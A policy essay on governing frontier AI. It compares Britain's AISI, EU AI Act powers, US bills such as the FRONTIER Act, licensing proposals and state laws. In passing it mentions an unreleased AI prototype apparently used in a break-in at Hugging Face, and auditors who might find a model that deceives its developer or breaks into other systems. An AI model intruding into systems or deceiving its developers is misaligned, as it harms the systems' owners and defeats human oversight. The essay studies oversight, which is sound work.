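Reynolds was concerned that Britain might take a legal step and, as a result, have "lost access to the frontier models". He did not say that AISI made a law unnecessary. He was talking about access for the whole country, but officials also feared that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early view of American systems, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

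A testing institute that depends on goodwill gives the companies and their home government a way to punish Britain for regulating, even if every voter knows how limited the institute is. This differs from legitimacy cover because the officials are worried about the institute, not reassured by it.

The fear is reasonable, since the White House did interrupt AISI's access. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so avoiding regulation had not protected the institute. Companies have also kept selling models in the EU despite the AI Act. That is only modest reassurance for Britain, which is an easier market to leave because it has less than a sixth of the EU's population. The Act also does not impose the duty Reynolds rejected, which would require a public body to test each model before release.

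Burnham came closer to using the institute as cover on 30 November. In the announcement *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations. He also pointed to £500 million in new money for programmes that included testing frontier AI and defending public services from cyberattack. The measures did not include a law on frontier developers.

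But Burnham also asked AISI to publish a letter about the risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much stronger systems. Burnham used the letter to argue that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and a government looking for an excuse to do nothing would have had little reason to publish it.

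AISI's findings give supporters of regulation good evidence, but the fear of losing access gives ministers a reason to hold back from legislating. The institute probably did not cause most of the delay, since American investment was already a reason for it. Its effect still matters because a law had a realistic chance, given the manifesto promise and the government's large parliamentary majority.

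### What the EU can demand

The AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A company using 50,000 H100 chips would pass that threshold in about six days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it.

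The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's powers work in stages:

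1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information from the developer.
2. If that is not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate the model. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

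A developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading answers or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, slightly more than Anthropic pays each month to rent xAI's cluster. A rich company might risk such a fine to protect a valuable secret, but it would probably worry more about losing the European market.

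The Commission's main package of amendments to the AI Act, the "digital omnibus" of November 2025, aimed chiefly to postpone the rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. It would delay them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The package did not seek to postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It would also have the AI Office supervise products that a developer builds on its own model, which could bring more of the largest companies' work under one regulator.

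As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a compulsory evaluation under these powers. It may have demanded information privately, and four months is a short time for an investigation. But nobody will know how effective the legal right is in practice until the Commission enforces it against an unwilling developer.

Most large AI companies have also signed a voluntary code that explains how to meet the Act's duties. Chatham House warns that the code is contested and vulnerable to political pressure. The duties also apply to companies that refuse to sign, which is an advantage over Britain's system, where a minister can only ask a company that declines AISI's tests to reconsider.

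France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for such models before it became law, according to Chatham House. Both later helped found EFAI, so the joint lab does not explain all of their resistance to strict rules.

### Systems used only inside a company

The AI Act's duties apply to models that developers place on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. The Act therefore probably did not cover the OpenAI prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. It more clearly covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but the break-in happened just before the Commission gained its powers.

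Two parts of the Act narrow this gap. The duty to assess systemic risks covers risks that arise during a model's development, so if a company eventually sells a model in Europe, the Commission can ask how the company contained it beforehand. The answer could reveal bad practice, but possibly after the most dangerous period has passed.

Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the EU AI Act, exempts a company's internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. If a company used an unreleased model to write most of the code for its public chatbot, the Commission could argue that the work was essential to the chatbot and that the Act applied. The company could reply that its engineers would have managed without the model. The Commission's argument might also fail because recitals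 help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own.

A company could probably keep its strongest AI system for its own research for a year without having any obligations to the European Commission. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also identified weak controls on internal use, training and containment as a gap. Neither the EU's rules nor Britain's give a public body a reliable view of the most advanced systems that companies have.

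### Testing models, reading records and sharing methods

A public body can learn what a finished model can do by testing it. AISI found through its own tests that OpenAI's tools could beat its hardest hacking test, and it did not need computers as powerful as OpenAI's to find this out. But the results apply only to the version tested, and the company may already be using a stronger one.

Internal records reveal more about upcoming systems. They include training logs, the company's own test results, incident reports and details of how its staff use unreleased systems. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It supplemented this with its own tests. Axios reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. An inspector with a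 right to read incident reports might have noticed them in time.

A company that expects inspectors can keep fewer records, so a right to see records should come with a duty to keep them. The AI Act partly provides this by requiring technical documentation and penalising misleading answers, but AISI has no comparable protection.

Sharing methods would go much further, because the company would have to teach the public lab how it trains its models. This is the only access that would do much to narrow the lag. At the rate of progress in methods that Scher and colleagues cite, a lab whose methods were two years out of date would need nine times as much computing power as the company to get the same result. If it also had only a thirtieth of the company's hardware, its total disadvantage would be 270-fold. Learning the company's methods would reduce that to 30-fold, which would still leave the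 lab far behind.

| Kind of access | United Kingdom | European Union | Would it keep a trailing lab informed? | Would it narrow the lag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | Voluntary, often before release | Compulsory on demand for models on the market | Partly | Hardly |
| Inspecting internal records | Voluntary | Compulsory on demand for models the Act covers | Yes, if it includes unreleased systems | A little |
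| Sharing methods with the public lab | No duty | No duty | Yes | Yes, but the hardware gap would remain |

A right to inspect records is the safest of these. A lab doesn't need to be able to copy private systems to warn the public about them. Sharing methods would give another organisation the ability to build dangerous systems, and a lab committed to open science might pass that ability on to everyone.

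EU law would not automatically give EFAI, the joint European lab, access to company information either. Companies give their information to the Commission, which must protect trade secrets and cannot simply pass it on to EFAI. The Commission could appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but they must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. If EFAI released its own model, its researchers might no longer qualify. The Commission might even have to supervise EFAI, because the lab's yearly computing allowance is about 14 times the systemic-risk threshold.

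The founders could solve this by creating a separate testing institute, or a separately managed division of the lab that never releases models. The division would be harder to defend, because the testers and the model builders would still have the same owners.

### Who can act on a finding?

Access alone only produces information. AISI is not a regulator, so if it found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could warn the company and ministers but not order the company to stop. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

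Companies act on some warnings because they want to protect their reputations and avoid causing a disaster. Suppose testers would find the danger in 80 per cent of dangerous models, and companies would voluntarily fix half of those. Testing would then prevent harm from 40 per cent of dangerous models. If a regulator could force companies to fix 90 per cent of the models identified as dangerous, the same tests would prevent harm from 72 per cent of dangerous models. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the value of testing can depend on whether companies fix the dangers it finds. The models that companies would choose not to fix may also be the most profitable.

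The EU is better placed here because Article 93 lets the Commission take a model off the European market. Withdrawal would protect Europeans from a dangerous product, but it would not stop a company in California from training the model or using it internally, and it would come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Metreweli wants independent researchers to examine these models before release too. For the most dangerous systems, requiring permission before training or release would offer more protection than a power to withdraw a product.

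Access can make stronger rules more likely even without a power to act. AISI's letter carried weight with Burnham partly because the institute had tested the companies' models itself. To influence Parliament as well, the institute must be able to publish its conclusions. Burnham chose to release this letter, but another prime minister might keep an embarrassing one private. A law that gave AISI access should also require it to publish its main findings, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

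### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about security. In his Chatham House essay, Elliot Jones notes that designing proper tests may require the ability to copy a model, and a copy could leak before anyone has tested it adequately. Anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and use the model without the company's knowledge. Each inspector with a copy would be another target for spies.

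Most testing does not require the company to hand over its weights. METR tested Mythos 5.1 through an interface, while Anthropic kept the model on computers it controlled. Inspectors can read sensitive records at the company's offices, and Jones suggests that some research into how models work internally may not need the latest models. If a test does require the weights, the inspectors should use a secure site and meet at least the same security standards as the company.

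The White House, by contrast, wanted to find and fix weaknesses in American systems before foreigners learned what the new models could do. That could justify a short delay for a model that is unusually good at hacking. It is a weaker reason to withhold every model from a close ally, particularly one the company is about to sell to the public. The two governments could test such models at the same time and share their findings.

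Companies also regard their training data, model designs and safety test results as trade secrets. This objection is strongest against sharing methods, because a competitor could save months of work by learning which experiments had failed, and weaker against inspection by a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality. Jones points out that aerospace companies already have to share information to meet safety requirements, and Metreweli compared independent AI testing with the safety assessments for aircraft and medicines. But AI companies change their products much faster than aircraft makers do, so inspectors would have to work quickly or their reports would be out of date.

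Voluntary access also has a disadvantage for the public. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of Mythos 5.1 before publication, although METR approved the final text. Some review is sensible, because an evaluator can reveal a dangerous detail by mistake. But an evaluator that needs the company's permission to see the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. With a legal right of access, it could publish an unwelcome finding without risking its access to the next model.

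## Licensing and audits of private developers in the United States

The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the European market, but the leading Western developers are American. A binding rule adopted alongside a public lab will therefore apply fully to them only if it becomes American law. As of December 2026, no American law required a developer to get permission before training, using or releasing a frontier model.

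### What makes a rule a licence

A company that needs a licence may not act until an official agrees, whereas most laws let a company act until the government shows that it has done something wrong. The difference matters most when tests of a system's safety are inconclusive, because a licensing authority can refuse permission, while a government without that power has to wait for evidence of danger. Registration, audits and incident reports give the government information but leave the decision with the company.

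The government could require a licence before training, before internal use or before release. Before training there is no model to test, so officials have to judge the developer's plans and use computing power as a rough guide to the danger. But refusing a licence at this stage costs the company the least, because it has not yet paid for the training run. By the time a model is ready for release, the company may have spent billions of dollars and will press hard for approval.

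A release licence lets officials test the finished product with its safeguards in place, but on its own it would have missed the unreleased prototype behind most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A licence for internal use would cover such systems, but it is the hardest to define, because developers run unfinished versions of a model throughout training to check its progress. The law could require permission when a company first gives the model access to the company's code or networks.

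### The Senate's testing bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate) in September 2025. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a level that 50,000 H100 chips would pass in about 58 days. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release a covered system without taking part, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

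The bill requires developers to take part in testing but sets no pass mark. The department would test a system and send the developer a report, and the developer could still release the model immediately, even if the report was alarming. Press accounts nevertheless made the bill sound like a licensing scheme. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) wrote of fines for operating "without government clearance", and the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) described "testing and approval".

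Besides banning unauthorised release, the bill covers any developer that takes steps to start a large training run. Officials could therefore probably demand the weights of a system that its developer had no immediate plans to release. The bill is best understood as a way to gather evidence for licensing, since the Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules, including licensing requirements.

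S. 2938 has made little progress. Senator Marsha Blackburn joined as a sponsor in March 2026, but PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, lists no votes, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee in September 2025 as the latest action.

### The House's audit bill

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. It has five original co-sponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the bill to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Its threshold is again 10^26 FLOP, but here the total includes later training of the same model.

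Under the bill, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement with the Department of Commerce. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and officials would have no power to reject it on safety grounds. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day, compared with the about $41 million a day that Anthropic pays to rent xAI's cluster.

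Large developers would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it, and report the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The very largest would face a second kind of audit, to assess whether the plan is good enough. The bill would require a government licence for the auditors who do this, but not for developers. These auditors would report at least every six months and could see unredacted records, including those on internal use.

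The auditor could recommend changes, and the developer would have to explain its response within 14 days. The bill lists no direct penalty for rejecting the advice, although later regulations might make some corrections mandatory. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Each day of disobedience could cost $10 million, and deliberate violators could go to prison for up to ten years. This is the strongest power in either bill, because it covers systems that a company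 never sells. It still differs from a licence, because the company can carry on until the government justifies stopping it.

The tiers leave a gap for companies with little revenue. A company counts as large only if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A laboratory that sold nothing could spend $20 billion and still be exempt from the registration and audit rules. It would have to report grave incidents and obey emergency orders, but officials would know much less about what it was doing.

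Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This protects small developers from an expanding law, but if training methods keep improving, safety would require lowering the threshold. At the rate cited by Scher and colleagues, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^25 in two years, and the law would no longer cover it.

The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary would have to follow the bill's procedure to repeat the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 on that ground. This would give companies more protection from arbitrary decisions but leave officials fewer options in an emergency.

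According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), 11 AI bills had left committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. One would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits from advanced AI developers, a description that matches the FRONTIER Act. Neither that bill nor the Senate's had become law by early December. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

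### Proposals for real licences

Belfield's plan would introduce licensing gradually. Companies would first notify the government of a frontier training run, then submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to produce safety cases. Eventually a regulator would have to approve the run, much as regulators approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A "release gate" would also let officials demand more tests or stronger safeguards before authorising a model's release.

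Belfield also explains how a government could make companies comply. Only developers that accepted oversight would be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run. To catch secret runs without seeing the work on the chips, auditors could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with unreported training. Most of these checks concern training, so a company with an approved model would have considerable freedom to use it internally unless the approval set conditions.

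*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes requiring licences from the start. National AI safety institutes would become regulators, giving a body like Britain's AISI the regulatory power it lacks. Developers would need a licence to train a system using more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the two American bills. They would have to show how they would reduce the risks and shut the system down if those risks became unacceptable.

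Data centres and cloud companies would need their own licence if their machines could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. About 250 H100s reach that level if each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Such a cluster would need just over three years to complete a 10^25 FLOP run, so the regulator would know about a site long before it was large enough to train a licensed model quickly. A third licence would cover applications built on approved models, with automatic approval for those that added no significant capability.

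ControlAI would also ban some capabilities even below the thresholds, including the ability to improve or develop other AI systems. According to Leicht, AI agents already do much of the programming at leading companies, so a strict reading would outlaw their ordinary work. A regulator would have to decide which kinds of AI help to allow, and that decision would probably matter more than the computing threshold.

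### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state can fine a company that breaks these rules, but it does not decide whether the company may train or release a model.

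New York has opened registration under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, about what Anthropic pays to rent one computing cluster for 35 minutes. Registration identifies developers to the state but does not mean the state has approved their models.

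Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though not until 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can expose a company that breaks its own promises, but a company with weak promises may pass.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, and the wording covers any requirement to obtain approval before training or release. It could therefore prevent California from creating a licence even if Congress never created one. Whether the three existing laws would survive depends on what "new" means, since the clause applies to enforcing laws as well as adopting them. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes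 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have blocked state laws for three years, whereas the July bill gives no end date.

This may still be a good exchange for safety. The states would give up the power to add rules, and the country would gain audits of internal use and a federal power to stop a dangerous system. But the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order and does not have to. If an administration never used that power, the country would have given up future state rules and received only reports in return.

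### The federal order and the White House Accord

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. It set up a voluntary scheme for developers to let the government examine some models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, a May draft had allowed 90 days, and some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. Both versions included a statement that they did not authorise mandatory licensing.

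Trump had postponed the signing because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The clause against licensing, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, says only that nothing in that section authorises a licence, so Congress could still pass a licensing requirement.

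The public cannot easily judge how the scheme works. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump in September, complained that the process was confidential and asked him to publish the framework.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They promised internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the text is "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

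On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. Each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, with no penalty for missing the deadline, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Standards for the controls and reviews by company boards follow in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

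The auditors will assess whether systems work as their designers intended. That could uncover a model that deceives its developer or breaks into other systems, but it might miss one that works as intended and can also help a customer make a biological weapon. An auditor who finds either problem can only report it, and the company remains free to continue.

| Measure | Is permission required? | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
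|---|---|---|---|
| Senate testing bill | No | Join federal tests before release | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | No, but officials could halt a model in an emergency | Registration, reports and audits | Not passed |
| Belfield's plan | Eventually, before training and release | Safety case and tests | Proposal |
| ControlAI's plan | Yes, before training and for some applications | Plan to reduce risks | Proposal |
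| California SB 53 | No | Published framework and incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Published framework and incident reports | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Annual audits from 2028 | Starts in January 2027 |
| White House Accord | No | Auditors and internal controls, by voluntary agreement | First deadline on 31 December |

### Is a public programme standing in for rules?

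The United States has large public AI programmes. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which links the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. In the order, he likened its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But no official appears to have presented the mission as protection from catastrophic AI risk or as a reason not to regulate developers. When Trump moved against state AI laws by order a few weeks later, he objected to a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes.

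The Genesis Mission could provide political cover more easily than EFAI, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among its partners. A senator opposing regulation could cite their work for the national laboratories, as Senator Levin cited the carmakers' joint research. The Senate's testing bill would also create a conflict of interest, because the department that depends on these companies for its research programme would have to test their models.

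California's SB 53 is a more encouraging example. It sets rules for developers and includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, which depends on funding from the legislature. The public project did not displace the rules because the legislature adopted them together. The rules are mild, so the example shows only that a government can combine a public project with disclosure duties, not that it could combine one with licensing.

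The Accord is a much better candidate for political cover than either programme. It came when the administration was under pressure. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing development would be good. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump compared the Accord to a constitution and said it "really is a form of protection". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the Accord's terms for the companies as "police yourselves".

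The Accord also includes most of the leading American developers, so it resembles the industry-wide programmes that most reduced support for strict laws in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. But audits could also make a law easier to pass, by showing that companies can operate under them and by creating firms able to conduct them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. If Congress enacted them unchanged, audits would become compulsory, but developers would still not need a licence.

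The American case therefore weakens the idea that a public lab keeps private developers from being regulated. The administration avoided licensing because it feared losing the country's technological lead and because industry objected, and it used a voluntary agreement when it wanted something to show voters. The June order would probably have looked much the same without Genesis.

### What other countries can reach

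EFAI's seven founding states do not host the main American developers, so they cannot require a licence for a training run in Texas or for internal use of a model in San Francisco. They can set conditions on sales, on data centres in their territory, and on equipment that passes through it.

The seven countries' most direct leverage over a developer is control of sales in their markets. A country could bar a company from selling a model unless the company had let inspectors examine how it trained the model and how it used the model before selling it. Like the AI Act's duties, this condition would apply to work done in America only if the company wanted to sell the result in Europe. If all seven countries acted through the EU, they could deny the company a much larger market.

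Rules on data centres are easier to enforce, because officials can visit the buildings. The EU could require approval for large training runs in its planned gigafactories. But this would mostly burden European developers, as would a compute ceiling that applied only in Europe.

Control of chipmaking equipment is potentially stronger. The Netherlands could refuse to let ASML sell or service its machines for chip factories that supplied unlicensed developers. But this would hurt the chipmakers before it affected the developers, and machines already in Taiwan would keep working for some time. ASML also relies on American parts, so Washington could retaliate. The Dutch government seems unlikely to take that risk alone to enforce a licensing rule that the United States opposed.

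California is unusually well placed to regulate frontier developers because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. It could regulate their internal use of AI more directly than the European Union can. A federal law that barred California from licensing these companies would therefore be a serious setback for European governments that want binding rules on them, unless the federal government created its own licence.

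European governments could still use American rules. If Illinois's audits begin in 2028, the EU could ask companies for the full reports as a condition of selling there. This would take the companies little extra work, since the audits would already exist. European officials would learn more than they could from the public versions, but they would still have no say over training in America.

### Objections to licensing

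A licence could entrench large companies. If an application costs $20 million, it adds 2 per cent to a $1 billion training run but 20 per cent to a $100 million one, and a rich company can also wait longer for an answer. Belfield replies that only a few companies can train frontier models at all, usually once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost them little compared with the run. This argument is persuasive at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but less so at ControlAI's 10^25, where EFAI would need a licence to use even a tenth of its yearly computing time on one model. Governments could charge small developers less and set deadlines for decisions, but a threshold low enough to catch efficient dangerous models will also cover some smaller firms.

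The regulated companies might also capture the regulator. Its staff would need expertise found mostly in the industry, and might hope to work there again. The companies also have money for politics. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Audits have a similar weakness when developers choose and pay their auditors. The FRONTIER Act would forbid payments that depended on the result and require Congress's auditor to report each year on the independence of the licensed auditors. But the licensed auditors would still want their clients to rehire them.

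Voluntary rules are just as open to industry influence, since executives reportedly helped to delay the June order. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic cited competitive pressure when it dropped a firm promise not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards. He also cites the political economist Steven Callander, who argues that a new industry gains political power while officials are still learning how to regulate it. Waiting until officials know more could therefore give the industry more control over the resulting rule.

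Wallsten is wary of legislating early because, in a fast-moving field, a bad rule can misdirect investment and become hard to reverse. He would first fund an independent institute of about 14 scholars, at $12 million a year, to study how governance affects companies' behaviour. A public lab could also advise the regulator. Congress could introduce a temporary licensing requirement, which it would have to renew, without waiting for either. The Senate's testing programme would similarly expire after seven years.

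The fear of driving work abroad has had the most influence in Washington. If the American lead over China is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a 30-day halt in development would use up a sixth of it, and a 90-day halt would use up half. But a review before release does not halt development, because the company can keep improving the model and train its successor while officials test it. Requiring a licence before training could shorten the lead more, especially if officials were slow, though a developer could apply while still building the data centre.

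American companies would find it hard to avoid a licensing requirement by moving abroad. A frontier training run needs many advanced chips, and the US government could refuse to export them to an unlicensed project. Congress could also apply the requirement to American companies wherever they train. Neither step would restrain Chinese developers, so if the United States imposed a strict licence, it would still have to reach an agreement with China or accept a smaller lead.
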